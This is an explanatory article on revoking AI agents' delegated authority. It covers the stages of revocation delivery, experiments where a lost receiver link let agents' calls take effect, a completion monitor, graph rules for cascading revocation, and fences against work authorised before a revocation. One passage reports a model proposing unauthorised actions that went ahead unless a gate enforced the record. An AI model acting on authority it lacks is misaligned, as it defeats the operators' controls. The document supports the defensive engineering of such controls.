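In their October 2026 paper, Liu and colleagues divide the route of a revocation into six stages. In their set-up, gateways get revocations through a service called a receiver, which passes the events to the group of gateways assigned to it.

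| Stage | What has happened | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| C0, issuer committed | The issuer has recorded the revocation | The control plane marks delegation D-17 as revoked |
| C1, queued | The sender has stored a signed event for delivery | The event is waiting in the queue |
| C2, transport acknowledged | The receiver has acknowledged the event | The control plane gets a success reply |
| C3, persisted | The receiver has verified the event and stored it | The event would survive a restart of the receiver |
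| C4, gateway enforced | Every assigned gateway has stored the refusal and sent a receipt | Both gateway copies refuse refunds under D-17 |
| C5, effect prevented | No effect has come through any of these gateways during a stated period | The payment company's records show no refund under D-17 in the next ten minutes |

Liu and colleagues call a revocation complete only under this condition:

Complete(e, W) = C0(e) and, for every gateway g in G(e), C4(g, e) and C5(g, e, W)

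Here e is the delegation, G(e) is the set of gateways that may accept it, and W is the period of observation. The formula omits C1 to C3 because they show that the message is making progress, and how it got there doesn't matter if every gateway refuses the calls and no effect follows. C5 also needs evidence from a source other than the gateway, because a gateway can mistakenly report that it refused a refund.

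### Why a stored event is not enough

No amount of evidence from C0 to C3 can establish completion. Suppose that in two cases with the same signed event, the issuer has recorded the revocation, the sender has queued it, and the receivers have acknowledged and stored it.

- In the first case, every gateway then installs the refusal and denies all further calls.
- In the second case, the connection between one receiver and one gateway fails. That gateway keeps its old copy and allows a call, which takes effect.

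A program that only has evidence up to C3 has the same records in both cases, so it must give the same answer. "Complete" would be wrong in the second case, but if the program answers "not complete", it can never confirm a revocation that worked. Better analysis of the records won't help, because the cases differ only after the records end.

Given this argument, an engineer can either collect evidence from C4 and C5 or make a stronger assumption. For example, the engineer could assume that every message reaches its gateway within a fixed time, or that a gateway refuses calls once it loses contact with its receiver. The engineer should test any such assumption, because the conclusion depends on it.

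### The experiment on sixteen machines

Liu and colleagues then built the second case on sixteen rented machines in one Amazon cloud region. Eight of the machines ran eight gateways. The other eight ran two receivers, an identity server with its database, a file service, a database service, a program that sent the calls and a controller that caused the fault. The identity server was Keycloak, a widely used open-source product, which sent real "session revoked" events under the standards described earlier.

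Receiver A served gateways 1 to 4 and receiver B served gateways 5 to 8. In each phase, the test program spread 225 calls evenly across the gateways, so 113 went through A's and 112 through B's. The calls came from recordings of agents on MCPMark, a benchmark of tool-use tasks. The recordings lacked the details of each call, so every call in the experiment either created a file or added a row to a database. The researchers counted the files and rows directly instead of relying on the gateways' replies.

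The fault was one firewall rule on receiver B that blocked only B's messages to the gateways. Keycloak could still reach B, calls could still reach the gateways, and the gateways could still reach the file and database services. Refused calls or missing files therefore couldn't have resulted from a general breakdown.

The experiment had thirty blocks, each with three phases:

1. In the normal phase, the session ended, both receivers passed on the revocation, and the gateways denied all 225 calls.
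2. In the faulty phase, B acknowledged the event and stored it, but none of its gateways got it. They allowed all 112 of their calls, and every one of these took effect. A's gateways denied the other 113.
3. In the recovery phase, the researchers removed the firewall rule. B's gateways received the revocation and sent their receipts, and again all 225 calls failed.

Half the blocks began with the faulty phase and half with the normal one, and recovery always followed the fault. The recovery phase shows that the gateways could refuse the calls all along and lacked only the message. Over the thirty blocks, the fault let through 3,360 calls, which created 1,680 files and 1,680 rows. The researchers repeated the whole experiment on sixteen newly set-up machines and got the same numbers.

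The 49.78% share (112 of 225) follows from the chosen layout and is not a failure rate. B served half the gateways, and if it had served only two, the share would have been about 25%. The researchers therefore knew the number before they ran the experiment. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that, for the same reason, sixty identical blocks are not sixty independent observations. The experiment shows what happens once a receiver loses contact with its gateways, but not how often working systems lose that contact.

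Keycloak was not at fault, since it had delivered the event and received an acknowledgement. The researchers wrote the receivers, the gateways and the adapter that matched sessions to delegations, so other products might handle a lost connection differently.

In a related test, one receiver fetched its events by polling. Its gateway allowed calls until the receiver polled, then denied all 225 calls that followed. But adding polling as a second delivery method doesn't automatically repair the gap. Once a receiver acknowledges a pushed event, Keycloak treats it as delivered, and later polls return only events that are still pending. One repair that Liu and colleagues suggest is to keep each event pending until the gateways' receipts arrive.

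### The same gap in a policy engine

The gateways ran the researchers' own code, so the gap might have been peculiar to it. To check, they repeated the test with Open Policy Agent (OPA), an independent program that many companies use to decide whether to allow a request. One copy of OPA controlled file calls and another controlled database calls. After the receiver had stored the revocation, a tool called Toxiproxy cut off updates to the copy that controlled file calls.

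The file copy allowed all 112 file calls, and all of them took effect. The database copy denied its 113 calls. The first experiment's total was coincidentally also 112, but those calls were B's share, half of them for files and half for rows.

A fault in the original gateway code is therefore an unlikely explanation. This test was smaller than the first, because everything ran on one machine and the researchers still supplied the adapter.

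### Live agents

Unlike a recorded call, a live agent can respond to a refusal by retrying, switching to another tool or giving up, so Liu and colleagues also tested MCPMark's own agent, unmodified, with GPT-4.1 mini. The agent did each of ten file and database tasks twice with its authority intact, twice with a revocation that reached the gateway, and twice with a revocation that stopped at the receiver, for a total of sixty runs.

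The revocation came after the agent's first tool call. The test program held back the call's result, ended the session and waited until two receivers had verified the event. It then gave the result to the agent, which chose what to do next.

| | Revocation reached the gateway | Revocation stopped at the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 20 |
| Runs with later calls | 17 | 18 |
| Later calls | 31, all denied | 344, all allowed |
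| Effects | 0 | 145 (66 on files, 79 in databases) |
| Runs with an effect | 0 | 16 |

The two call counts can't be used as denominators to compare rates, because the treatment affected how many calls the agent made. The agent usually gave up after the gateway refused one or two calls, but when calls succeeded it carried on with its task and made about nineteen per run. Many of those only read something, which is why 344 calls had 145 effects.

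The agent also passed the benchmark's own check in only four of the sixty runs, so the effects came mostly from unsuccessful attempts. A more capable agent might need fewer calls or make more changes. Because the runs covered only one older model and ten tasks, they establish little more than that the gap persists when an agent chooses its own actions.

An earlier and much smaller test used three agents, one of which assigned work to the other two. The agents produced one file action and one database action, which the researchers replayed unchanged under each condition. The gateway accepted the file action because of the fault, but denied the database action.

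### The completion monitor

Liu and colleagues wrote a program that combines evidence from the different stages to determine when a revocation is complete. Somebody must first register the revocation, the gateways, the expected calls and the observation period. None of these can change later, so nobody can make a revocation look complete by removing a gateway that hasn't reported. Abak's draft fixes the list of targets in advance for the same reason.

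The monitor then collects the gateways' receipts, their decisions on each call, and separate observations of effects. It returns one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | When the monitor returns it | What the shop could do |
|---|---|---|
| Complete for the stated bounds | Every gateway has sent a receipt, every expected call has an observation, the period is over, and no call or effect got through | Close the incident for these gateways |
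| Partial enforcement | At least one gateway has sent no receipt | Find that gateway and block its route to the payment company |
| Indeterminate evidence | All receipts have arrived, but some observations of effects are missing | Ask the payment company for its records |
| Violation | A gateway allowed a call, or an effect happened | Stop the route, then trace and reverse the refund |

Once the monitor finds a violation, that verdict is permanent. Suppose a gateway pays a refund under the revoked authority at 10:05 and sends a receipt at 10:06 confirming that it now enforces the revocation. A rule that only counts receipts would report success. The monitor records that the gateway now enforces the revocation but keeps the violation verdict, because the refund was still paid. It ignores exact duplicates of evidence, rejects a second version that contradicts the first, and gives the same verdict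 after a restart.

The monitor handled all fourteen prepared test cases as expected. The researchers then compared it with two simpler rules on the eight cases that concerned the verdict. The revocation was complete in only one of those eight.

| Rule | Correctly reported as complete | Wrongly reported as complete |
|---|---|---|
| The receivers have stored the event (C3) | 1 | 7 |
| Every gateway has sent a receipt (C4) | 1 | 5 |
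| The monitor (C0 to C5) | 1 | 0 |

Under the C3 rule, every case counted as complete. Requiring receipts corrected only two of the rule's seven errors. Of the other five cases, one still had an open observation period, one lacked evidence of effects, and three had a call or effect that had already got through. The researchers made this comparison after the tests, on cases they had written to exercise the monitor. The table therefore illustrates which mistakes each rule can make, but doesn't measure how often a company using C4 receipts would be wrong. For most incidents, receipts from every gateway would be much better than an acknowledgement from the queue.

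Reaching a verdict is quick. With eight gateways and 225 calls, 95% of verdicts took no more than 1.31 milliseconds, and with 1,024 gateways, 95% took no more than 7.49 milliseconds. Storing the evidence is slower because the program writes each item to disk separately. Storing 1,024 receipts took 3.8 seconds, and storing 10,000 observations of effects took 10.2 seconds. A large company would have to write the items in batches.

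### Using such a monitor in the shop

In the first experiment, the researchers knew every call in advance, but the shop can't know which refunds its agent will attempt. With the live agents, the researchers had to compile the list from the calls the agents made, and they present the resulting verdict as a check on what happened. The shop could register a few harmless test calls for each gateway copy. To check for effects, it could search the payment company's records for refunds made under the revoked delegation.

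Until the verdict is reached, the agent may still be active. Liu and colleagues mention three options for high-impact work: hold new calls until the receipts arrive, send each call to a central service for an immediate check, or end the affected parts of the task. For refunds, holding the calls delays customers by a few minutes. An agent that runs a hospital's bed list might need the central check instead, because its work can't wait.

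The monitor also accepts identifiers for the first three stages from whoever registers the revocation, without verifying them with the issuer. If someone tampers with the stores of receipts and observations, its verdict cannot be relied on. The tested version runs on one machine.

The monitor's list of gateways is the part most likely to be wrong in practice. Suppose the shop's traffic rises during a sale and its hosting software starts a third gateway copy from a week-old image. That copy starts with week-old permissions and isn't on the monitor's list. The two registered copies refuse refunds and the monitor reports that the revocation is complete for them, but the third copy keeps paying refunds. Searching the payment company's records by delegation instead of by gateway would reveal those refunds. To prevent them, a new copy should fetch the current epoch of every delegation before it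 accepts its first call, and the control plane should add the copy to the monitor's list when it starts.

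## Which sub-agents should lose authority when one delegation is withdrawn?

A completion monitor can confirm that every listed gateway refuses delegation D-17, but it cannot determine which other delegations should have ended with it. The refund agent may have passed its authority on to other agents, and some of them may also have separately granted authority that nobody wants to withdraw.

Engineers can draw delegations as a graph, with an arrow from each party that grants authority to the agent that receives it. A root, here the support manager, is a party whose authority everyone accepts without further proof. An agent has authority if a path of arrows leads to it from a root. Each permission needs its own graph, because permission to read orders doesn't authorize an agent to make payments.

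Suppose the shop now has a payments agent that pays refunds for both the refund agent and a returns agent, which handles goods customers send back. The manager authorised both the refund agent and the returns agent, each of them authorised the payments agent, and the payments agent authorised a currency agent to pay refunds abroad. An engineer then withdraws the refund agent's delegation to the payments agent. The returns agent's delegation still stands, so the payments agent and the currency agent should keep working. A cascade that cuts off the payments agent and everything below it would cause over-revocation, where agents lose authority they should keep, and would also stop refunds for returned goods.

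In a second case, the arrows form a chain into another company. The manager authorises the refund agent, which authorises a claims agent in the shop, which authorises the delivery company's agent to pay compensation on the shop's account. If the engineer withdraws the refund agent's delegation to the claims agent, both the claims agent and the delivery company's agent should lose the permission. A cascade that follows only the shop's own records stops at the claims agent. The result is under-revocation, where the delivery company's agent still appears to have authority to pay.

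### VERA's rule

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, proposed a rule in August that handles both cases, provided that any one valid route is enough to give an agent authority:

T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

G is the graph, e is the withdrawn delegation, reach(G) is the set of agents that some route connects to a root, and the backslash means "except those in". The control plane lists the agents that had authority before the withdrawal and those that still have it once e is removed. Agents that appear only on the first list lose their authority. They are exactly the agents for which every route from a root used the withdrawn delegation, because any route that avoided it would still exist.

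In the shared case, reach(G) contains the manager and all four agents. Removing the arrow from the refund agent to the payments agent doesn't change that set, because a route through the returns agent still reaches the payments agent and the currency agent. No agent loses authority. In the chain, reach(G) contains the manager, the refund agent, the claims agent and the delivery company's agent. Removing the withdrawn arrow leaves only the manager and the refund agent, so the claims agent and the delivery company's agent lose their authority.

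Although the result in the shared case is empty, the withdrawal still requires the payments agent to refuse new requests from the refund agent. If the manager also withdraws her own grant to the refund agent, the refund agent loses its authority, but the payments agent keeps its own.

Checking whether an agent still has an incoming arrow would not be enough. In the chain, the arrow from the claims agent to the delivery company's agent remains after the claims agent has lost its authority. Two agents that authorised each other would also each keep an incoming arrow after losing their last route to the manager.

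| What the operator revokes | Who loses authority in the shared case | Who loses authority in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| One delegation, by VERA's rule | Nobody | Claims agent, delivery company's agent |
| The receiving agent, whoever authorised it | Payments agent, and the currency agent, which has no other route | Claims agent, and the delivery company's agent, which has no other route |
| The whole subtree from the receiving agent down | Payments agent, currency agent | Claims agent, delivery company's agent |
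| The subtree, but only inside the shop | Payments agent, currency agent | Claims agent only |

Revoking the payments agent has the same effect here as revoking its subtree. If the returns agent had also authorised the currency agent directly, the currency agent would keep its authority when the payments agent was revoked, but lose it when the subtree was revoked.

When each credential has only one parent, a cascading revocation removes exactly the authority that came from the revoked credential. *ACAP* (2026), a draft design for delegation credentials, stores the full chain of identifiers back to the root in each credential, so each has one line of descent. The payments agent could hold two such credentials and lose only one. But its currency agent's credential descends from only one of the two. If that one is revoked, the currency agent can't continue until the payments agent issues it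 a new credential.

Over-revocation has happened in ordinary database software. In PostgreSQL, if a user has passed a privilege on to others, the *REVOKE* command fails unless the administrator asks for a cascade, which also removes the privilege from those others. From version 8.0, the cascade had a fault. Lane reports in *Fix cascading privilege revoke to notice when privileges are still held* that it removed dependent users' privileges even when the person who had granted them still held the right to do so through another grant. Lane's correction made the cascade check for the other grant first.

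### Two withdrawals at once

Suppose one engineer withdraws the refund agent's delegation to the payments agent while another withdraws the returns agent's delegation to the payments agent. If the control plane checks each withdrawal against the original graph, it finds the other route still in place each time, so no agent loses authority. But both routes are gone, so the payments agent and the currency agent should stop.

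The control plane therefore has to remove all the withdrawn delegations before it looks for routes. Removing them one at a time also works if each calculation starts from the graph left by the previous one. The error occurs when two copies of the control plane read the same old graph, so changes to one graph should go through a single queue or a database transaction that detects the conflict.

Liu, Yu and Jiang measured this on 200 random graphs of 80 agents each, using 39,991 sets of two to four delegations to the same agent. Combining the separate results missed at least one agent in an average of 21.25% of each graph's sets, and never missed more than five agents. Real revocations may not resemble random ones, but several parents lose authority together when an operator shuts down a whole project, reverses a policy or responds to a stolen key.

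### What the replay tested

To test the rule on working software, they ran LangGraph workflows, recorded which agent called which, and converted the calls into signed delegations. They ran each of 25 combinations of workflow and input twenty times, producing 500 traces and 2,000 delegations. An agent had more than one parent in 13 of the 25 combinations. The repeats show that the software gives stable results, but they don't enlarge the sample of graph shapes, which is 25.

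The researchers then withdrew 1,960 delegations, one at a time. A subtree cascade revoked exactly the right agents in 35.7% of withdrawals, and a cascade confined to one organisation did so in 49.0%. The confined cascade missed at least one agent in each of the 880 withdrawals that should have affected another organisation.

In 320 of the withdrawals, a shared agent had another parent. In all of them, VERA's rule preserved the agent and the subtree cascade revoked it. These results follow from how the two methods are defined, because the researchers selected cases with a surviving route. They show that the program applies the rule correctly to real framework traces, but they do not show that agents in use share sub-agents this often.

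The subtree cascade is a fair comparison for designs in which each delegation has one parent. The paper names the Agent Passport System as an example, citing a February draft. Under the September revision, *Agent Passport System (APS)* (Pidlisnyi, 2026), a revocation invalidates every chain that depends on the revoked delegation, which is closer to VERA's rule.

The subtree cascade performed worse on larger generated graphs. With 100 to 2,000 agents, some far better connected than others, it revoked too many agents in every sampled withdrawal. The average excess ranged from 5.9 agents in the smallest, sparsest graphs to 79.7 in the largest, densest ones. On another 200 random graphs, it revoked too many in 63.5% to 100% of withdrawals, depending on how the researchers chose the delegation to withdraw. They present these results as stress tests, not estimates of how often the fault occurs.

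Their evidence closest to software in use came from a search of 28 open-source LangGraph applications, which yielded 47 graphs. In 31 of these, at least one component had several parents. But the graphs show the order in which components can run, and a developer may connect two components without either one delegating authority to the other.

### Which records the control plane must keep

A list of current permissions is not enough to apply the rule. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong et al., 2026) gives an example in which an organisation authorises agent A, which authorises agent B to export data. In a second version, the organisation has also authorised B directly. The agents have the same access in both versions. If the organisation withdraws its grant to A, the export must fail in the first version but may proceed in the second, because B still has its direct grant.

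Even a complete map of which agents can reach which others does not show such differences. Choi and colleagues prove that, with N agents besides the root, at least 2^(N(N−1)/2) different situations can share the same map yet need different answers after some later revocation. For ten agents, that is 2^45, or about 35 trillion. A control plane can easily record the difference with 45 yes-or-no facts, one for each optional grant, but it loses them if it merges redundant grants to tidy its records.

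A summary in an agent's memory can lose them in the same way. Choi and colleagues gave models pairs of cases that needed opposite decisions and counted a pair as correct only if the model decided both cases correctly. GPT-5.6 got 30 of 32 pairs right from the full history but none from a 256-token summary, because the summaries of the two cases were identical. In another test, Qwen and Gemma kept their own notes as grants and revocations arrived, and got 57 and 61 of 96 pairs right. They got 94 and 88 right when given an exact record instead.

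The authorisation record therefore belongs in the control plane, with a gate that enforces it. In each of two sets of 128 runs, Qwen proposed eight unauthorised actions. All eight went ahead when the program treated the record as advice, and none did when a gate enforced it. The cases were synthetic and covered few models.

### What the delivery company can verify

The delivery company needs to know whether its agent has lost authority, but it can't look at the shop's records. In VERA, the organisation that grants a delegation signs it, and the receiving organisation signs a complete list of the delegations its agent has accepted. Only the granting organisation may sign a delegation's revocation. Because the delivery company gets the other organisations' public keys in advance, it can check a revocation without contacting a central service.

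The shop sends a proof that divides the agents with the permission into two groups.

- For each agent that keeps its authority, the proof contains one route of signed, unrevoked delegations from a root.
- For each agent that loses it, the proof contains the signed list of every delegation it accepted. Each of these must be revoked or come from another agent in the same group.

Together, the two groups must match a signed list of all the agents that had the permission, so the delivery company can detect an omitted agent. In the replay, the verifier rejected all 500 revocations signed by the wrong party and all 260 proofs that left out a delegation. A check for 2,000 agents took about half a second, and it runs once per revocation, not at every tool call. The proof was 69% as large as the full signed graph, so the delivery company would still learn a lot about how the shop organises its agents.

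This result does not cover whether revocation messages arrive. The calculation is correct only for revocations the delivery company has seen, so it can't help a gateway that missed one. Zhou and Zhang list state coordination among the things such mechanisms depend on.

The proof can also verify and still be wrong if a dishonest company signs a false list of the delegations its agent accepted. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) tested an A2A prototype with a related weakness. The prototype protected its evidence of authority with a shared key, so an authorised intermediary that had the key could alter the authority and still produce valid evidence. Separate signing keys for each organisation, as in VERA, let the receiver tell who made a statement, but contracts and audits still have to address whether the statement is true.

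### Authority that needs several grants

VERA's rule gives the wrong answer when an agent needs more than one route to keep its authority. Suppose refunds above £500 need grants from both the manager and the finance director. If the director withdraws hers, the graph still has a route from the manager to the payments agent, so the rule would still let the agent pay a £600 refund.

Zhu and Wang handle such cases by recording minimal support sets. Each set lists grants that together are sufficient for the agent's authority but would not be if any were removed, so no set contains another. After a withdrawal, the agent can keep its authority only if at least one set still contains only current grants. The first two policies below are their examples, and the other two apply the same method.

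| Policy | Minimal support sets | What remains after grant A is withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| A or B alone | {A}, {B} | {B} |
| A and B together | {A, B} | Nothing |
| Any two of A, B and C | {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} | {B, C} |
| A and B together, or C alone | {A, B}, {C} | {C} |

Each entry refers to one grant at one epoch. If the director gives her permission again next week, that is a new grant and doesn't revive work that relied on the old one. Pidlisnyi has a similar rule against "silent authority resurrection". Pidlisnyi also separates the two kinds of policy, so that independent chains may not be combined and collective authority must satisfy the combination declared for it.

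### Why a surviving agent needs a new basis for its work

In the earlier example, the shared payments agent might have an £80 refund waiting when the engineer withdraws the refund agent's delegation. The payments agent would still have authority through the returns agent. If it continued, it would use that authority, which the returns agent gave it for other work, to pay a refund that the faulty refund agent ordered.

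Zhu and Wang prevent this by storing with each piece of work the support set it actually uses. Another sufficient set does not let the work continue unless the control plane rebinds the work to it.

1. It finds a set that excludes the withdrawn grant and contains only current grants.
2. It makes the authorisation decision again for the work that remains.
3. In one indivisible update, it replaces the old set with the new one, without changing the operation or widening its permitted effects.
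4. It issues a receipt that works only once and names the old set, the new set and the operation.

In the shop, the returns agent's grant covers only goods that have come back. If the customer with the £80 refund has returned nothing, the second step fails and the refund should not go out. If the goods are in the warehouse, the refund can continue, and the log will show whose authority supports it. The currency agent doesn't inherit the change from the payments agent, so its work needs its own receipt or must be part of the same update.

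Zhu and Wang's test suite tests each kind of policy once. In the first test, work under grant A continued after an explicit switch to the current version of grant B. In the second, the work needed both A and B, and the program rejected an attempt that presented only B. These tests show that the program can apply the distinction, but a company would also have to record every support set correctly. If a record is missing or ambiguous, the work counts as unknown, and the wider protocol, which determines when withdrawn authority can have no further effect, won't report success.

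### When a blunt cascade is right

How far a revocation should spread also depends on the reason for it. Cramer and Casini, in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, compare an employee who moves to another job with one who has abused their rights. The permissions that the employee granted to others should stay in place after a job move but be revoked after abuse.

Replacing the refund agent with a repaired version is similar to the job move. If the shop withdraws the old agent's authority first, the claims agent and the delivery company's agent lose theirs too. The replacement should therefore issue its own delegations to them before the shop withdraws the old agent's authority.

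A stolen signing key is more like the abuse case. A thief with the refund agent's key could have authorised other agents and backdated the grants, so the shop can't reliably separate honest delegations from forged ones. Liu, Yu and Jiang accept that revoking a whole agent, or even all of an organisation's agents, is appropriate when a key is compromised. The shop should withdraw everything signed with that key together. It should also suspend agents below the refund agent that have another source of authority, because they may have accepted instructions or data from the thief.

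Deleting the grants may not be enough, since another agent could grant the same permission again a minute later. Cramer and Casini describe a revocation that adds a standing denial, which overrides new grants until somebody lifts it. They also warn that when a strong cascade deletes grants, who loses access can depend on timing. In their example, A has authorised both B and C, and then revokes B's rights. Under an older scheme, C loses its access if B granted it the same right just before the revocation, but keeps it if B had not yet done so, even though A's original grant to C is the same in both cases. Cramer and Casini avoid this by recording denials instead of deleting grants, so the system can still consider A's original grant when deciding whether C has access.

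Suspending every sub-agent downstream of the withdrawn delegation is also safer when the delegation records are incomplete and money is leaving the account. If the engineers suspend the agents instead of deleting their identities, stopping one by mistake causes some delay. They can then work through the delegation graph and restore each agent once they have found a chain of delegation to it that doesn't depend on the withdrawn one and have checked its queued tasks.

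## What happens to work authorised before the revocation?

The queued tasks that engineers must check before restoring a sub-agent have all passed a check already. Suppose the gateway allows an £80 refund at 10:00:00, both gateway copies apply the manager's revocation at 10:00:01, and the money leaves at 10:00:02. Every component has worked correctly, but the money leaves after the revocation because the refund passed its check while the authority was valid and nothing checked it again.

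Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, traces authority through five stages to find where somebody could still stop such a refund.

| Stage | In the shop |
|---|---|
| Grant | Delegation D-17 lets the refund agent pay refunds |
| Authorised request | The gateway allows one £80 refund under D-17 |
| Carrier | A message in the payment queue, and later a request held by the payment company |
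| Last preventable point | The last moment at which any component could refuse the payment |
| Effect | The £80 leaves the shop's account |

For a single tool call, the last preventable point is the commit point. For a request that passes through several systems, it is the last point at which any of them can still refuse the request. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also marks an earlier boundary, after which the control plane can no longer guarantee cancellation by itself. In the shop, a refund crosses that boundary when it is sent to the payment company. After that, only the payment company can refuse it, and once the company has irrevocably accepted it, a later change of epoch can't prevent the payment.

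Under Santos-Grueiro's definition, an effect that policy forbids is a failure from the moment it happens, even if compensation follows. Reversing a wrong refund therefore doesn't count as preventing it.

### Three claims about a revocation

A report that a revocation has worked could make any of three claims.

- **No new authorisations.** No further request can pass a check under D-17.
- **No unacceptable effects.** Nothing already authorised under D-17 can still cause an effect that the shop's policy forbids.
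- **No remaining work.** Nothing already authorised under D-17 can cause any effect at all. This state is quiescence.

A system can stop authorising new work and still produce an unacceptable effect. At 10:00:01 both gateways reject every new refund, but a second later the £80 refund authorised before the revocation goes out.

A system can also prevent unacceptable effects while authorised work is still pending. Suppose the manager decides that refunds already authorised may go out if the goods have reached the warehouse, and the relay that forwards payments checks the warehouse record before each one. Ten old refunds may still be waiting, but none of them can pay a customer who returned nothing. If her policy forbade every refund under D-17, the system could prevent unacceptable effects only by ensuring that none of the remaining refunds could go out.

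If an engineer empties the queue but forgets to revoke D-17, the agent will fill it again. Santos-Grueiro therefore considers a delegation ended only when it can produce no new authorisations and its old ones can produce no unacceptable effects, so harmless work may continue.

By this standard, a receipt from every gateway in the experiments by Liu and colleagues establishes only that no new authorisations will go through those gateways. Their monitor also checks for effects during a fixed period, so it would detect the £80 refund but not a refund that stays queued until the period ends.

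### Six tests and three repairs

Santos-Grueiro tested six routes from authorisation to effect in four systems: GitHub, which hosts software projects; NATS and Kafka, which store messages and pass them between programs; and Kubernetes. Most tests paused some work after it was authorised, changed the authority or the data, waited until the system reported success, and then released the work.

There were three kinds of repair. Binding attaches to the request the identity of what somebody approved, so the provider refuses anything else. Rechecking runs the check again after the last relevant change. A fence refuses old work at the point where it would take effect, or delays the report of success until that work has finished.

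| Route | What happened without the repair | Repair | Failures with the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub merge | Merged a commit nobody had approved, 25 of 25 | Bind | 0 of 25 |
| NATS, message delivered twice | Produced two outputs for one authorisation, 10 of 10 | Bind | 0 of 10 |
| Kubernetes, object changed after its check | Stored an object with forbidden privileges, 25 of 25 | Check again | 0 of 25 |
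| Kubernetes, permission removed after the check | Stored the object anyway, 30 of 30 | Check again | 0 of 30 |
| NATS, queue emptied | Published the result anyway, 30 of 30 | Fence | 0 of 30 |
| Kafka, permission removed | Wrote the record anyway, 10 of 10 | Fence | 0 of 10 |

With the repairs in place, all the work that should have finished did, so no repair succeeded just by blocking everything. The failure rates of 100% come from deliberately setting up the worst moment. Santos-Grueiro chose the routes for their variety and doesn't estimate how often such failures happen in practice.

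### A merge that may take a different commit

On GitHub, a programmer proposes a change as a pull request, and its latest saved version is called the head commit. Suppose an engineer has repaired the refund agent, a colleague has reviewed the repair, and a coding agent has to merge it into the main program. After the review but before the merge, somebody adds another commit to the pull request.

Programs can merge pull requests through GitHub's native interface, which GitHub documents in *REST API endpoints for pull requests*. According to Santos-Grueiro, a program can include the reviewed commit's identifier in its request, and GitHub merges only if the pull request's head still matches it. The merge tool in the tested version of GitHub's official MCP server has no field for this identifier. An agent limited to that server has three choices, none of which is good enough.

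- It can merge, and perhaps merge the unreviewed commit.
- It can read the head again, but the head may change after the last reading, however many readings it takes.
- It can give up, in which case the approved repair never reaches the main program.

A more capable model wouldn't solve this problem. Santos-Grueiro compares two cases that look identical to the agent up to its final reading. After that reading, the head stays the same in one case and moves in the other. Under any rule, the agent must act the same way in both cases, so it either risks the wrong merge or blocks the right one. Sending the identifier solves this because GitHub compares it with the current head and merges in one step.

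The 25 pairs of tests used the native interface. A single run through the MCP server confirmed that its tool merges the changed commit.

The missing field may be part of a wider pattern. Santos-Grueiro traced one safety-relevant control in each of 20 operations from the provider's interface, through the programming library, to the tool an agent sees. The libraries kept all 20 controls, but the tools kept 11, dropped two, weakened two and moved five to a different decision point. An engineer should therefore compare a tool's fields with those of the provider's interface before giving the tool to an agent.

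In NATS, binding prevents duplicates much as the keys in Khan's SoundGate do. The application attaches one identifier to everything it authorised as a single piece of work, and NATS stores only the first output with that identifier. But NATS keeps identifiers for a limited time, so when the limit was half a second, a retry after 0.8 seconds produced a second output. If the shop's retry job runs every hour, the service that detects duplicates has to keep identifiers for more than an hour.

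### Checking again after a change

In one Kubernetes test, the system checked a proposed object, and another program then added privileges that the check would have refused. Kubernetes can run a final check after all such changes, and the same rule caught every forbidden object when it ran there.

In the other test, Santos-Grueiro paused a request just after Kubernetes had confirmed the account's permission, then deleted the permission. New requests failed, but the paused one still stored its object when released. Adding a second permission check at release prevented this.

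The permission could still disappear in the short interval between that last check and the storage of the object. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* therefore distinguishes a check close to the effect, which shortens the interval, from a check in the same transaction as the effect, which removes it. If the shop keeps its permissions and order records in one database, a program can check the permission and update the order in a single transaction. It can't do this for a payment, because the payment company's records are in another system.

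### An empty queue with work outside it

An operator can purge a NATS queue, which deletes its stored messages. After the purge in Santos-Grueiro's test, NATS showed no messages stored, waiting for delivery or waiting for acknowledgement. But a program had already received one message and was partway through handling it, and the program published its result when the test let it continue.

The three zeros were correct, since they describe what NATS holds. NATS doesn't guarantee that a purge will interrupt a program that already has the message, and its maintainers told Santos-Grueiro that this separation was intentional.

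The shop's retry list has the same weakness. If the hourly job has already read the entry for an £80 refund when an engineer deletes the list, the refund still goes out.

The tested repair tracks each program that is handling a message and reports the purge as finished only when the affected programs have ended. Unrelated work continued during the wait. Binding each output to an authorised delivery would also satisfy the requirement in theory, but the live tests covered only waiting for programs to end.

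### A write after every broker has applied the revocation

Kafka keeps records in logs spread over several brokers. Each log has a leader, the broker that adds new records to it. A list of permissions specifies which accounts may write to the log. Suppose the refund agent orders payments by writing to one of these logs, and an engineer deletes the agent's permission. The engineer could treat any of three events as the end of the agent's access.

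| Event | What it establishes | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Kafka reports the deletion complete | The central record has changed | A broker that lags behind allows a new write |
| Every broker has applied the deletion | No new authorisations | A write that passed its check earlier reaches the log |
| Every broker has applied it, and all earlier writes have ended | No new authorisations, and no further writes from old ones | The agent writes through another account that nobody considered |

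Santos-Grueiro's first analysis stopped at the second row. It correctly showed that every broker had applied the deletion, but its model of Kafka ended at the permission check, and the leader adds the record to the log only after that check. In the test, a write paused between these two steps reached the log after every broker had applied the deletion.

To cover this gap, Santos-Grueiro built Effect Fence, which works as follows.

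1. When a broker authorises a write, it notes the current epoch.
2. Before adding the record to the log, it confirms that the epoch is still current and enters the write in a register. The entry stays there until the record is in the log.
3. A revocation closes the epoch. From then on, the broker refuses any write from that epoch that is not already in the register.
4. The fence waits for the registered writes to finish.
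5. It reports success when no old write is left in the register and every broker has shown that it has applied the deletion since its last restart.

The writes in step 4 still reach the log, and the fence reports "done" only after they have all arrived. The engineer can then read the log and know that the list of old payment orders is complete. Each payment is a separate effect with its own last preventable point, so the program that reads the log may still be able to refuse the payment.

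### Testing the fence

Santos-Grueiro tested the fence with different parts removed, running each version eight times. Blocking new writes without waiting for old ones failed every time, as did waiting once while still accepting new writes. Holding up everything on the leader worked, but it also delayed other accounts. The complete fence held up only writes under the revoked permission.

In 120 more trials, the fence never reported success while an old write was still under way. Santos-Grueiro also compared the fence with the broader block by holding one old write open for at least 1.5 seconds. Unrelated writes finished during the hold in all four runs with the fence and in none of the four with the broader block.

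A broker that restarts may have out-of-date permissions. In ten trials where a broker rejoined without the fence, an unwanted write got through each time. With the fence, no unwanted writes got through, and the authorised writes still finished.

The table gives the median change from unmodified Kafka over twelve paired runs. The delay is the time within which 99% of writes finished.

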